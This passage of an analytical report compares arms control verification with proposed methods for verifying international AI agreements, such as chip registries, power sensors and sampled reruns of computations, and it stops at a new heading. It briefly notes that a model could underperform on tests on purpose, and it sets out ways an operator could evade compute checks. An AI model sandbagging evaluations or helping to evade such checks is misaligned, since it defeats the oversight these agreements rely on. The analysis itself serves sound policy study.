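Up to 30 Americans therefore lived beside the plant. They could patrol its perimeter and weigh, measure and scan any railcar big enough to carry an SS-20, but they could not enter the plant. The scanner's images were too coarse to reveal a missile's design. Eight times a year the inspectors could also choose a canister and have it opened. The Soviet Union could not predict which canister they would pick, so hiding even one SS-20 among the SS-25s was risky.

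Soviet inspectors had similar rights at a plant in Magna, Utah, which had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II missile until 1987. No American plant posed the same problem as Votkinsk, so the United States offered Magna to make the monitoring reciprocal. The Soviet Union probably learned less from Magna than the United States did from Votkinsk, but the arrangement let Moscow present the monitoring as an exchange between equals.

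### Why Washington gave up its own demand

Coe and Vaynman compare two rounds of negotiation. They report that in the first, from 1980 to 1983, the United States wanted "anytime anywhere" inspections. The Soviet Union feared that these would reveal secrets about missiles the treaty would not ban, and American officials worried about exposing their own stealth technology, radar and industrial processes. In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the United States moved towards inspecting a single production plant, with a scanner like the one later used at Votkinsk. Both sides judged that this posed only a mild risk to their secrets, and both understood that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations.

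The first round is weak evidence that inspections prevented a deal, because the two sides also disagreed about almost everything else. The Soviet Union opposed any new American missiles in Europe and wanted British and French forces to count towards the Western total. It walked out of the talks in November 1983, as American deployments were about to begin.

The events of 1987 are better evidence, and they also show that Washington kept its toughest demand for longer than Coe and Vaynman's account suggests. That March, the United States proposed short-notice inspections of suspect sites "on demand", with no right of refusal, and about 200 resident monitors on each side. An American official quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Unveils Plan to Verify Missile Cuts* accepted that the Soviets could in principle ask to visit CIA headquarters, but expected them not to because the United States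 would then ask to visit the KGB's.

Few American officials expected Moscow to accept the whole package. But in April Mikhail Gorbachev offered US Secretary of State George Shultz more extensive verification than the United States was ready for, according to documents the National Security Archive (2019) published. That summer Gorbachev's foreign minister proposed very strict inspections of missile factories and chemical weapons sites.

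American agencies then had to consider what Soviet inspectors might see in the United States. Time magazine reported that the FBI, the CIA and some NATO allies resisted the American proposal because they feared Moscow would agree to it. "Nobody thought seriously about what the impact on us would be," said Jack Mendelsohn of the Arms Control Association. Frank Carlucci, the president's national security adviser, acknowledged in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In Focus* that the intelligence agencies were divided over the prospect of Soviet inspectors in American plants. In late August the United States narrowed its demand for challenge inspections to a few facilities.

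The Reagan administration had another explanation. Gorbachev had agreed in July to eliminate all these missiles worldwide, instead of leaving each side with 100 warheads outside Europe. The administration said this would leave no working factories or launch sites to inspect. A total ban did make checking easier, but missiles could still be hidden elsewhere. The CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* conceded that the agreed inspections could not guarantee against a hidden missile.

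Kenneth Adelman, then head of the US arms control agency, thought this hardly mattered. He argued in the Los Angeles Times article *Cheating on Arms Treaty Not Worth It, Experts Say* that Moscow had deployed the missiles to intimidate Western Europe, and that nobody would be intimidated by missiles they didn't know about. This argument is persuasive about political pressure but less so about war, in which a secret missile would still work.

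The American retreat is better evidence for Coe and Vaynman's theory than the contrast between the two rounds. Other terms were largely settled by then, and the United States gave up access it had wanted once it seemed likely that it would have to grant the Soviet Union the same access. The Soviet change of position owed at least as much to politics. Gorbachev wanted a quick agreement that would lead to larger cuts in long-range weapons, and his government had already concluded that inspections would do little military harm.

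### New START's counts, data and notifications

INF inspections ended in 2001, but American monitors stayed at Votkinsk until December 2009 under START I, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. Its successor, New START, took effect on 5 February 2011 and limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. It had no permanent monitoring. Russia had come to see the arrangement at Votkinsk as one-sided and agreed instead to give 48 hours' notice before a new missile left the plant.

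Each side could make 18 inspections a year, up to ten at bases with deployed missiles, submarines or bombers, and up to eight at places such as storage sites and test ranges. At a missile base, the host told the inspectors how many warheads each missile carried, and they chose one missile to check. The host opened the missile's nose and could cover each warhead before the inspectors looked, so they could count the warheads without seeing their design.

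These visits were useful mainly because inspectors could check what they saw against data the two governments had exchanged. Twice a year each side gave the other figures on its weapons and their locations. Every missile and bomber had an identification number, and the owner had to notify the other side when one moved between bases, entered service or left it. An inspector who found the wrong missile at one base would have reason to doubt the rest of the database. By early 2023 the two sides had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications, or about six a day.

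Both governments paused inspections in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic, and the inspections never resumed. In 2021 the two countries extended the treaty for five years, the most it allowed. In August 2022, six months after invading Ukraine, Russia said it would not admit American inspectors, complaining that Western sanctions and visa rules kept Russian inspectors from reaching the United States. It suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023. Perkovich's *No Losers* describes the suspension as ending Russia's part in the treaty's transparency process. In response, the United States stopped sharing its data and most notifications.

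President Putin said the West was helping Ukraine attack Russian strategic bomber bases while asking to inspect them. Ukrainian drones had struck one such base in December 2022, so the fear had some basis. But American satellites could already watch the bases, and an inspection would mainly have added a count of weapons. Russia was probably also trying to pressure Washington over its support for Ukraine.

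Russia said it would still observe the limits, and the United States did not accuse it of greatly exceeding them. For three years each side had to rely on its own satellites and intelligence, which can count silos and submarines but cannot reliably count the warheads inside a missile. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year after the treaty ended, but did not offer to resume inspections. New START expired on 5 February 2026.

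### When rivals take the risk

Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), asks why governments accept intrusive terms from rivals they distrust. She has catalogued about 225 arms control agreements since 1713. She argues that agreements become more likely when political upheaval in one country, such as a new leader, a changed cabinet or public unrest, makes others less sure of their old judgment of it, even if they do not believe the new government is friendlier.

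Suppose, using invented numbers for illustration, that a deal is worth 3 to a state if its rival complies. If the rival cheats, the state loses 5 without inspections but only 1 with them, because it finds out early. The expense of inspections and the secrets they expose take 0.5 from the state's payoff. Having no deal is worth 0.

| Chance that the rival would cheat | Deal without inspections | Deal with inspections |
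| --- | --- | --- |
| 90 per cent | −4.2 | −1.1 |
| 50 per cent | −1.0 | +0.5 |
| 10 per cent | +2.2 | +2.1 |

A state that is nearly certain its rival will cheat refuses both a deal with inspections and one with light reporting. If an upheaval moves its estimate of the chance of cheating to 50 per cent, it will accept the deal with inspections, which Vaynman calls "risking". States that trust each other can often manage without a formal agreement, but if they start to have doubts, they may "hedge" by signing one with light reporting.

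The INF talks fit this pattern fairly well. On 10 September 1987, Reagan's advisers argued in a Miami hotel about how much verification to require and whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate. Moscow was also studying American politics. In February 1987, Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev urged him to stop tying an INF deal to limits on other weapons, and the Soviet leadership agreed the next day. The National Security Archive describes Yakovlev's memorandum as mainly about Reagan's domestic position, which a scandal over secret arms sales to Iran had weakened. Yakovlev treated that weakness as a reason to move before Reagan left office. His argument differs slightly from Vaynman's because it depends more on a deadline than on doubt about American intentions.

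New START followed changes of president in Russia in 2008 and the United States in 2009, though the approaching end of START I was reason enough to negotiate. Leaders change so often that a researcher could find a recent upheaval before almost any treaty. Vaynman claims only that upheaval makes agreement more likely on average, so a few well-chosen cases cannot prove or disprove the claim. Domestic politics can also prevent agreement. Perkovich argues that negotiated limits become impossible when leaders expect compromise with a foreign rival to hurt them more at home than it benefits them, and thinks that American party politics has reached that point.

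### What two members could not control

Because only two countries were involved, negotiators could write rules for particular weapons and places. They could build a monitoring system around one difference between two Soviet missiles and name the plant where it would operate. Each side could also respond to an abusive inspection with one of its own. The two sides settled practical disputes in small joint commissions, a standard feature of these treaties according to UNIDIR's *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in Arms Control* (2019). No third country could hold up the work the way Georgia and Russia held up the Open Skies quotas.

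The inspection rules were so specific, though, that they did not cover new kinds of violation. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. Inspections had ended 13 years earlier, but they would probably have missed the missile anyway, since they covered sites connected with the old missiles. American intelligence found the violation without inspectors. The United States gave notice of withdrawal on 2 February 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, and the treaty lapsed six months later. A treaty between two rivals ends when either leaves, whereas Open Skies continued after its two most important members left.

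China was the other large gap in the INF Treaty's coverage. In 2017 the American commander in the Pacific told Congress that about 95 per cent of the missiles in China's land-based force would have violated the treaty if China had been a member. China did not want to give them up, and American officials cited them as a further reason to leave. New START had better coverage, since its two members owned nearly 90 per cent of the world's nuclear warheads, but China's arsenal was growing quickly when that treaty expired.

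Adding China would require more than extending the same inspections to a third country. Perkovich points out that the United States wants enough weapons to deter Russia and China at once, but each of them would see such a force as a threat and build more weapons. Russia also wants future limits to include British and French weapons. Inspectors could count everyone's missiles accurately and still not help these governments agree on how many each should have.

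## What comparisons across many treaties show

The six arms control cases show how particular governments reacted to particular inspection rules, but they are too few to show how common each reaction is. Political scientists have looked for general patterns by comparing large numbers of treaties, mostly environmental and human rights agreements. These are numerous and often open to every state, whereas many arms control treaties have had only two members.

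### Monitoring in 211 environmental treaties

Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?*, counted how many countries had ratified each of 211 global environmental treaties and protocols by 2006. The totals ranged from 1 to 180. The researchers recorded whether each text included features such as numerical targets, monitoring or aid for poorer members. They then fitted a negative binomial model, a standard method for counts that vary widely, and adjusted for older treaties having had more time to attract members. They expected targets, monitoring and enforcement all to discourage countries from ratifying.

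| Feature of the treaty | Difference in ratifications | Statistically significant? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Specific numerical targets | 30% fewer | Yes |
| Monitoring | 5.7% more | No |
| Enforcement | 6% more | No |
| Procedure for settling disputes | 29% more | Yes |
| Aid available to all members | 79% more | Yes |
| Aid for developing countries | 648% more | Yes |

Bernauer and colleagues compared treaties that have targets, monitoring or enforcement with otherwise similar treaties that lack the feature. Treaties with targets had fewer ratifications, as they expected, but treaties with monitoring or enforcement did not. They conclude that countries do not seem to stay away from treaties because of monitoring, and that negotiators do not always have to weaken a treaty to attract members.

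The monitoring estimate is imprecise. Its standard error implies a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 22 per cent fewer ratifications to 43 per cent more, so the data are consistent with monitoring either moderately deterring or moderately encouraging ratification.

Aid for developing countries had by far the largest effect. According to the model, a treaty that would otherwise get 15 ratifications would get about 112 if it offered such aid. Some of that difference probably comes from the drafters' aims, since negotiators who need nearly every country to join are also the most likely to offer aid. Bernauer and colleagues acknowledge this problem and could not fully correct for it.

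### Why a related study seems to disagree

Spilker and Koubi (2016), in *The effects of treaty legality and domestic institutional hurdles on environmental treaty ratification*, reached a less encouraging result. Both had worked on the earlier study and reused much of its data, but they looked at the timing of ratification instead of the final total. Each observation records whether a given country ratified a given treaty in a given year. The data cover 220 treaties and about 160 countries between 1950 and 2000, for a total of 538,036 observations.

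They called a treaty "hard" if it had at least two of three features: numerical targets, monitoring and enforcement, and a procedure for settling disputes. In any given year, a country's odds of ratifying a hard treaty were about 24 per cent lower than its odds of ratifying a soft one. Suppose a country has a 5 per cent chance each year of ratifying a soft treaty. Its chance of joining within twenty years is then about 64 per cent, compared with about 54 per cent for a hard treaty. (The 5 per cent is invented. In the data, countries ratified in fewer than 1 per cent of the observations.)

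The coding does not support the conclusion that monitoring deters countries, although the result looks like evidence for it. Both studies published their coding for the same nine well-known treaties.

| Treaty | Monitoring (2013 study) | Enforcement (2013 study) | Monitoring and enforcement (2016 study) | "Hard" (2016 study) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UN climate convention | Yes | No | No | No |
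| Kyoto Protocol | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Desertification convention | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Montreal Protocol | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Law of the Sea convention | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| High Seas convention | No | No | No | No |
| MARPOL, on pollution from ships | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Whaling convention | Yes | No | No | No |
| Migratory species convention | Yes | No | No | No |

The 2013 study counted eight of the nine treaties as having monitoring. The 2016 study combined monitoring with enforcement, so only Kyoto and Montreal, which had both, still counted. The other six had monitoring but no enforcement, and they received the same score as the High Seas convention, which had neither.

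The desertification, Law of the Sea and MARPOL treaties counted as hard anyway, because they had numerical targets and a procedure for settling disputes. The whaling and migratory species treaties counted as soft although they had monitoring. Comparing hard treaties with soft ones is therefore very different from comparing monitored treaties with unmonitored ones.

Spilker and Koubi got the same result when they required only one of the three features, or all three, and they infer that any one of them is enough to deter countries. But every version included numerical targets, which the earlier study had already linked to fewer ratifications, so targets alone could explain the result. Spilker and Koubi considered entering each feature separately but didn't, because they wanted to measure the effect of hardness as a whole. The two studies are therefore compatible, and neither shows that monitoring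 keeps countries out.

Spilker and Koubi also found that countries whose constitutions require a legislative supermajority to approve treaties had about a third lower odds of ratifying in a given year than countries that require no legislative approval. A simple majority requirement made no significant difference. The United States alone did not account for the supermajority result.

Other researchers disagree even about targets. *The Participation Dilemma* (Bellelli, Aftab and Scarpa, 2022) surveys the statistical work on why countries ratify environmental treaties. It describes a study by Leinaweaver of 55 regional and global agreements, which found that treaties with precise targets had more ratifications, possibly because the targets made the commitments more credible. The survey also lists monitoring among the features that can make a treaty more ambitious without deterring members,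 but this claim is too confident because it relies on the imprecise estimate from the 211 treaties. The survey is more cautious about the field as a whole, concluding that the evidence is too limited to confirm or refute the theory.

### Human rights treaties and optional complaints

Mulesky, Sandholtz and Zvobgo (2024), in *Do Human Rights Treaty Obligations Matter for Ratification?*, measured depth of obligation more carefully than the environmental studies had. They counted the demanding obligations in each of the ten core global human rights treaties, provision by provision. States were less likely to ratify treaties with more of these obligations. When they did ratify, they were more likely to attach reservations, which are formal statements that exclude or change part of a treaty for one member. This is good evidence that depth deters states, but it is little help in judging whether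 monitoring does, because nine of the ten treaties have a committee that monitors compliance.

The optional complaint procedures attached to some of these treaties are more useful for that purpose. They let individuals complain to the treaty's committee about their own government. These procedures separate closer scrutiny from deeper obligations, because treaty members can decline them. The table shows how many members had done so by December 2000.

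| Treaty | Members that had not accepted individual complaints |
| --- | --- |
| Covenant on Civil and Political Rights | 33% |
| Convention against Torture | 66% |
| Convention on racial discrimination | 79% |
| Convention on discrimination against women | 92% |

The figure for the women's convention exaggerates governments' reluctance because its complaint procedure was only just entering into force, whereas the other three had been available for more than a decade. Many governments that accepted a ban on torture evidently did not want a committee to hear about individual cases. Others may not have bothered to accept the procedure, and the figures cannot show how many would have rejected the treaty if complaints had been compulsory.

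A repressive ruler who controls the courts may risk little by letting treaty committees hear complaints, because the committees cannot force a government to follow their findings. A democracy with independent judges may have a much harder time ignoring those findings.

Cole's *Sovereignty Relinquished* studied states' commitment to the two main human rights covenants between 1966 and 1999. Spilker and Koubi cite it among the evidence that strong enforcement or substantial commitments reduce ratification. But most research on human rights treaties has covered only a few prominent agreements. Von Stein's *Exploring the Universe of UN Human Rights Agreements* assembled data on many more and found that the usual selection gives an unrepresentative picture.

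### What happened as the trade system grew

A treaty's effects can also change after it enters into force. Bearce, Chernoff and Eldredge (2021), in *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, studied the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which began operating in 1948, and the World Trade Organization (WTO), which replaced it in 1995. They estimated how much more two countries traded if both were members, after allowing for other influences on trade. Both institutions increased trade most when they had the fewest members, and the effect shrank as more countries joined until it was statistically insignificant.

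Bearce and colleagues blame consensus decision-making. Each new member could block new rules, and under the GATT a country that lost a dispute could block the ruling against it. Members could also replace banned tariffs with kinds of protection the rules did not yet cover. Similar problems with consensus arose in the biological weapons talks and the Open Skies commission. But membership in the trade system mostly grew over time, so the effect of more members is hard to separate from other changes in world trade.

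The study measures what an agreement achieved, not how closely anyone monitored it or how many countries were willing to ratify it. It suggests that wide membership can make an institution less effective later, even if its founders did not weaken the original text to attract members.

### Weak clauses and missing treaties

Bernauer and colleagues recorded monitoring only as present or absent, so a treaty that requires a national report counts the same as one that sends inspectors into factories. The UN climate convention, for example, counts as monitored, though it mainly relies on countries reporting on themselves. They tried finer scales, but these left many categories with few or no treaties and made the coding less reliable. They accept that most of the monitoring clauses in their sample may be little more than nominal. Their result therefore suggests only that light monitoring does not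 keep many countries out of environmental treaties.

Failed negotiations cause a larger problem, because a researcher can count ratifications only for a finished treaty. The draft protocol on biological weapons, for example, would not appear in a dataset of ratifications. Suppose governments start negotiating ten treaties with strict inspections and ten with none. Disputes over inspections end six of the first ten negotiations. Governments finish the other 14 treaties, which get 150 ratifications each. A comparison of those 14 would show no effect of inspections on membership, even though inspections had prevented six agreements.

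Negotiators can also weaken a treaty's inspection provisions before any state ratifies it. The test ban's negotiators did this to satisfy China, making inspections harder to approve. A yes-or-no measure of whether a treaty has monitoring would count the test ban as a monitored treaty with 179 ratifications, but would not capture that concession.

Bernauer and colleagues reply that if negotiators always removed whatever might put countries off, finished treaties would attract similar numbers of members, which they do not. The researchers also repeated the analysis for groups of countries divided by income, population and type of government, in case powerful states had obtained terms that suited only them, and the main results held.

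These checks show that drafters leave some objections unresolved, but not that these include objections to inspections. Negotiators may have removed the most unpopular inspections while keeping unpopular targets. The researchers think they probably underestimate how much targets deter countries from joining, and perhaps how much monitoring does too.

Counting every country equally also hides gaps in coverage, which these studies do not measure. The test ban would look like a great success by number of ratifications, but it cannot enter into force until nine particular states ratify it.

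### Bargains that failed and bargains that succeeded

Coe and Vaynman avoid part of the selection problem by studying negotiations, including some that produced no agreement. For each negotiation, they ask whether spies and satellites could have detected cheating and, if not, whether inspections would have revealed too much.

The conferences between the world wars come closest to a controlled comparison. The same governments discussed warships, aircraft and armies, but agreed only on warships. The Washington and London naval treaties limited the size, total tonnage and guns of large warships without inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and Britain's naval command expected to hear of a new one fairly quickly. Spies might miss a ship slightly over the tonnage limit, but officials thought small violations hardly mattered. The treaties restrained naval competition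 until the mid-1930s.

Limits on aircraft and armies would have needed inspectors, because factories could switch from airliners to bombers and conscription gave a country trained men it could call up quickly. Inspections were feasible, since the Allies had closely supervised Germany's disarmament after the First World War, and British and French officials thought the system had worked. But Britain did not want similar inspections at home. In 1932 its naval command warned that some stocks of war material had fallen "to a dangerously low level". American officials worried that Japan would learn too much about the Philippines' defences.

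British ministers were particularly worried about what France would learn from inspections. Britain had promised in the 1925 Locarno Treaty to help defend France against a German attack, and inspections might have shown that it could not keep that promise. Keeping the inspectors' reports from Germany would not have solved this problem. In Coe and Vaynman's model, by contrast, inspections do harm by helping a rival.

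Limits on land and air forces faced other obstacles besides inspections. France wanted to remain stronger than Germany, Germany wanted equal treatment, and Hitler took Germany out of the disarmament conference in October 1933. But British officials had objected to inspections before then, and they gave their reasons in private papers, where they had little need to invent an excuse.

In 1964 the United States proposed freezing both superpowers' missiles and bombers at existing levels, with extensive inspections. The Soviet Union refused the inspections. American officials also decided privately that they did not want Soviet inspectors in their own missile plants, because the visits might reveal details of American warheads. In the SALT I agreements of 1972, the two governments limited missile silos and missile submarines without inspections. They chose silos and submarines because satellites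 could count them but could not reliably count the missiles themselves. The Space Review quotes the CIA's director, Richard Helms, as calling photographic satellites "the primary means of verification for SALT".

The United States had flown photographic satellites since 1960, but their images had improved by 1972. The military balance had also changed. In 1964 the Soviet Union had far fewer long-range missiles than the United States, and a freeze would have made that gap permanent, so Soviet leaders would probably have rejected it even if satellites could have verified it perfectly. By 1972 the Soviet Union had caught up. SALT I therefore shows that better satellites can remove the need for inspectors, but it is weak evidence that poor satellites caused the 1964 freeze proposal to fail.

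Failure had the worst consequences in Iraq. The country had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, yet the United States invaded in 2003 largely to end them. Coe and Vaynman draw on research by Gregory Koblentz to show that the regime had good reason to fear inspections. The security agency responsible for hiding the weapons programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, so a search of its offices or the presidential palaces could have revealed how to get past his guards. The CIA was supporting his opponents and had placed people on inspection teams.

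In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discussed whether inspections threatened the regime's safety, and almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to sites connected with that safety. This is strong evidence that Iraq obstructed inspections to protect the regime. Koblentz found no evidence for the common alternative explanation, that Saddam wanted Iran to think he still had banned weapons.

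It is less clear that a deal would otherwise have followed. Coe and Vaynman argue that without the danger to the regime, Iraq would have accepted full inspections and avoided the war. But Iraq also planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended, and removing Saddam had been official American policy since 1998. Coe and Vaynman cite the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, as proof that thorough inspections were practical, but the group worked under a military occupation, which no government would accept as part of an agreement.

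Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in the settings they studied account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. The cases are therefore important, but that figure does not measure how often fear of inspections prevents agreement. Coe and Vaynman chose the cases themselves, and several of the failures had other plausible causes. A better test would start with every serious arms control proposal, including those that governments rejected, and record how much access each one required. Without such a list, these histories cannot show how common the tradeoff is, although they are better evidence that it exists than the statistical studies are.

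### From pollution to weapons

The result on monitoring in environmental treaties probably does not apply to intrusive arms inspections. A country that reports its emissions reveals little that would help a rival attack it, so it has much less reason to refuse. The result is more relevant to less intrusive measures, such as annual declarations or sensors like those in the test ban's network.

Spilker and Koubi expect their finding to apply to human rights treaties, but less to treaties whose members can punish a violation in kind. A country gains little by polluting more when its neighbour does, so environmental treaties depend more on their own monitoring and enforcement. If a rival builds banned missiles, however, a country can build missiles too. A "hard" arms control treaty would therefore not necessarily also have 24 per cent lower odds of ratification.

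The effect of deeper obligations is more likely to apply in other fields, since it appears in both environmental and human rights treaties, despite Leinaweaver's contrary result on targets. This effect gives some statistical support to Raustiala's expectation that demanding agreements attract fewer members.

Trade restrictions also seem to encourage countries to join both environmental and arms control treaties. Neumayer's study of six environmental treaties, as described by Bellelli and colleagues, found that a country's level of trade affected ratification only for the three that restrict trade. This is consistent with the effect of the Chemical Weapons Convention's trade penalty on American chemical producers.

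Aid could also attract members to security treaties, but probably not the members that matter most for verification. In the study of 211 environmental treaties, aid had a stronger effect on participation by the poorest countries, few of which have advanced weapons industries or large chemical plants.

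## Proposed AI verification methods, from least to most intrusive

Arms inspectors have mostly looked for things they could count or weigh, such as missiles, uranium and thiodiglycol. They would have much less to see in an AI data centre, which looks almost the same whether its chips are answering customers' questions or training a model that an agreement forbids. Training builds a model by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, to fit large amounts of data. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, so the weights are among an AI company's most valuable secrets.

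Under an AI agreement, inspectors might need to establish who holds the specialised chips, whether anyone has carried out a training run above an agreed size, what a data centre is running, and whether a model passed the required tests. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem into checking what an operator declares and finding what it leaves out. Inspectors have to confirm that the operator described its computations truthfully, that those computations obeyed the rules, that its known data centres ran nothing else, and that it has no hidden ones. An operator that cheats needs to evade only one of these checks and will presumably choose the weakest, so even excellent tests of declared models are of little use if nobody is looking for undeclared chips.

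### Ten methods ranked by access

The table starts with methods that need nothing from the inspected state. The order and the list of likely objectors are judgments based on how earlier treaties fared and how far each method reaches into a data centre, not on negotiations or surveys of governments or companies. Most of the lead times are estimates from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt dangerous AI development.

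| Method | Access needed | Secrets exposed | Violation it could detect | Readiness | Likely objectors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Satellite and energy monitoring | None | Location and rough size of sites | Large undeclared data centres, unreliably | Available now | Few, since states cannot prevent it |
| Declarations and incident reports | Written reports | Whatever the form asks for | None alone, but other evidence can contradict a report | Available now | Armed forces, for their own sites |
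| Chip registries and supply-chain tracking | Sales records and checks of serial numbers | Who owns how many chips, and where | Missing or diverted chips | Registry within a year, but older chips are hard to trace | Chip makers, cloud companies, states under export controls |
| Interviews and whistleblower channels | Private contact with staff | Potentially anything staff know | Any violation that enough people know about | Within a year | Security agencies, governments that restrict speech |
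| Outside model tests | Use of the model, sometimes its code | Abilities and weaknesses, possibly weights | A model that fails, or a different model in use | Tests exist, but proving which model took them needs 1–4 years | Developers, armed forces |
| Data-centre visits | Entry to buildings | Layout, equipment and security | Missing, extra or altered chips | Within a year | Armed forces, cloud companies |
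| Network or power sensors | Devices inside the data centre | Patterns of use, or more if a device leaks | Large undeclared computations | Prototypes in 2026 | Operators who fear spying or sabotage |
| Rerunning sampled computations | Code, data and weights, inside a secure facility | Only a verdict if the security works, otherwise nearly everything | False declarations | Pilot in 2026, 1–5 years to mature | Developers, security agencies |
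| Chip-based attestation | Features built into or beside each chip | A detailed record of each chip's work if the security fails | False or missing declarations | Basic versions on sale, 2–5 years for stronger ones | Chip makers, states that fear a remote shutdown |
| Permanent inspectors or jointly run facilities | Constant presence or shared control | Most of what happens on site | Most violations on site, none elsewhere | Joint data centres still to build | Nearly every state with frontier AI |

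The order would be quite different if the methods were ranked by what inspectors are supposed to learn. From rerunning computations in a secure facility, inspectors might learn only "pass" or "fail", which is less than they would learn by walking through the building. Rerunning computations is near the bottom of this table because it involves handling the model weights, so a security failure would do far more damage than a careless visit.

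### Methods that need little new technology

Satellites can spot the construction of data centres and their power supplies. Scher and Thiergart doubt that images can distinguish AI data centres from the tens of thousands of other data centres, or that they can always distinguish them from ordinary industrial buildings. Baker and colleagues therefore treat satellite images as a supplement that helps inspectors choose which sites to visit.

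Declarations are more useful if two organisations have to make them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a system in which a developer notifies its government or an international body before a large training run. The company renting out the chips confirms the notice before giving the developer access, so the developer would need that company's help to lie. The system is much weaker when a developer owns its data centres, as several of the largest do.

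Interviews and whistleblower channels depend on how many people know about a violation. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors that companies listed for three models and found 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. If each person who knows of a violation has an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 94 per cent with 287 people and 18 per cent with a carefully chosen team of 20. AI systems that take over engineering work would also reduce the number of people who know.

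In a model test, the developer does not want to hand over its weights, and the testers do not want the developer to see their questions in advance. The testers also have to know that the model they are testing is the one the developer will use. Even a secure test may understate the model's abilities, because the developer could deliberately make the model underperform, or the model could do so itself. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the Scher and Thiergart report, written in 2026, AI abilities were still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them.

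Visits are the most familiar method. Inspectors would count chips, match a random sample of serial numbers against a register, and install cameras to show whether anyone moves or alters the equipment. Inspectors stationed permanently at a site could watch the exits for chips, as American monitors watched the gates at Votkinsk for missiles. Scher and Thiergart recommend building AI data centres away from military installations and from other computing, so that inspectors see less that is unrelated to the inspection.

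### Chip accounting

Chip accounting resembles the way nuclear inspectors account for uranium, but it tracks chips and the hours they run.

Inspectors first need to know where the chips are. New chips are easier to track because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones. Millions of older chips are already in use without a central register. Scher and Thiergart still prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because developers are getting better at training one model across several sites.

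Next, the operator accounts for the chips' time. Suppose a data centre has 20,000 chips. Over 30 days they can work for 14.4 million chip-hours. The operator declares what they did, and inspectors manage to confirm 13.5 million chip-hours of permitted work. That leaves 0.9 million unexplained. If a forbidden training run needs 5 million, it cannot have taken place there that month. But six months of similar gaps add up to 5.4 million, as do six data centres with the same gap in one month. Inspectors therefore have to add up what they cannot explain across sites and over time. (These figures are invented, and a real threshold would depend on the chips and the rule.)

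The hours are also hard to confirm because chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a run declared at 10²⁵ operations that took 1.5 × 10²⁵. A simple calculation of what the run required would miss a third of the operations performed, and a dishonest operator could use that uncertainty to hide other computation.

Power meters and other sensors provide a separate estimate of how hard the chips are working. A government can disguise the readings fairly easily if it accepts a loss of efficiency. The readings are more useful if inspectors may also read the code once while measuring a permitted task. Inspectors can then compare later readings with the first ones and ask to see the code again only if the pattern changes.

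Inspectors could avoid much of this accounting by limiting what the chips can do. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange huge amounts of data, while answering text questions needs much smaller groups. An agreement could allow fast connections within groups of, for example, 128 chips and only slow ones between groups. Inspectors could check the cables and network equipment without seeing any code. Scher and Thiergart think this is possible with existing technology. But the limit on connections would hamper permitted work with images and video, and better methods of training over slow connections could defeat it.

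### Checking a sample of declared computations

A computer that repeats a calculation with the same model, inputs and settings should get the same result. Inspectors can therefore test an operator's records by repeating a few of the recorded calculations. For a training run, the operator saves copies of the model's weights at intervals, along with the data and settings used between them. The inspectors start from one saved copy, repeat the training up to the next, and check whether the weights match.

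The operator must commit to its records before it knows which ones inspectors will choose. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper from June 2026, Cankaya describes how the operator could use hashes to do this without handing the records over. A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Any change to the file produces a different hash, but the hash reveals practically nothing about the contents.

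1. Devices called network taps copy the traffic between a group of AI servers and the outside world, and calculate hashes of it.
2. The inspecting side receives the hashes, while the operator keeps the data.
3. The inspecting side later picks some hashes at random. The operator has to feed the matching data into a sealed set of computers inside its own data centre.
4. Those computers check that the data match the hashes, repeat the computations and apply the agreement's rules.
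5. The inspecting side learns whether the sample passed and, if not, which hashes caused the problem.

If a share *p* of the computations break the rules and inspectors check *n* at random, their chance of finding at least one violation is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, assuming each check is reliable. A 95 per cent chance takes about 300 checks when 1 per cent of computations break the rules, and about 3,000 when 0.1 per cent do. The total number of computations hardly matters, so 3,000 checks work about as well for a billion as for a million. The failed biological weapons protocol would have sent people to about 90 facilities a year, whereas computers could make thousands of these checks a day.

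Sampling is good at catching large-scale violations but usually misses rare ones. A single forbidden computation among a million would escape 3,000 checks 99.7 per cent of the time. Sampling therefore suits a limit on long training runs much better than a ban on single requests, such as asking a model for a dangerous recipe.

Accurate records can also fail a check, because chips round off numbers and the order in which they add them affects the last digits. The operator therefore has to log details such as the type of chip, the software version and how many requests the chips handled together. If one rerun in 10,000 still failed for innocent reasons, 3,000 checks a day would cause a false alarm about every three days. Cankaya wants the parties to agree in advance how to investigate a mismatch, since a government that can blame every anomaly on a malfunction has less to fear from getting caught.

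An operator could also invent plausible records of training that never happened. Baker and colleagues propose extra tests for this but consider the problem unsolved.

### Attestation by the chips themselves

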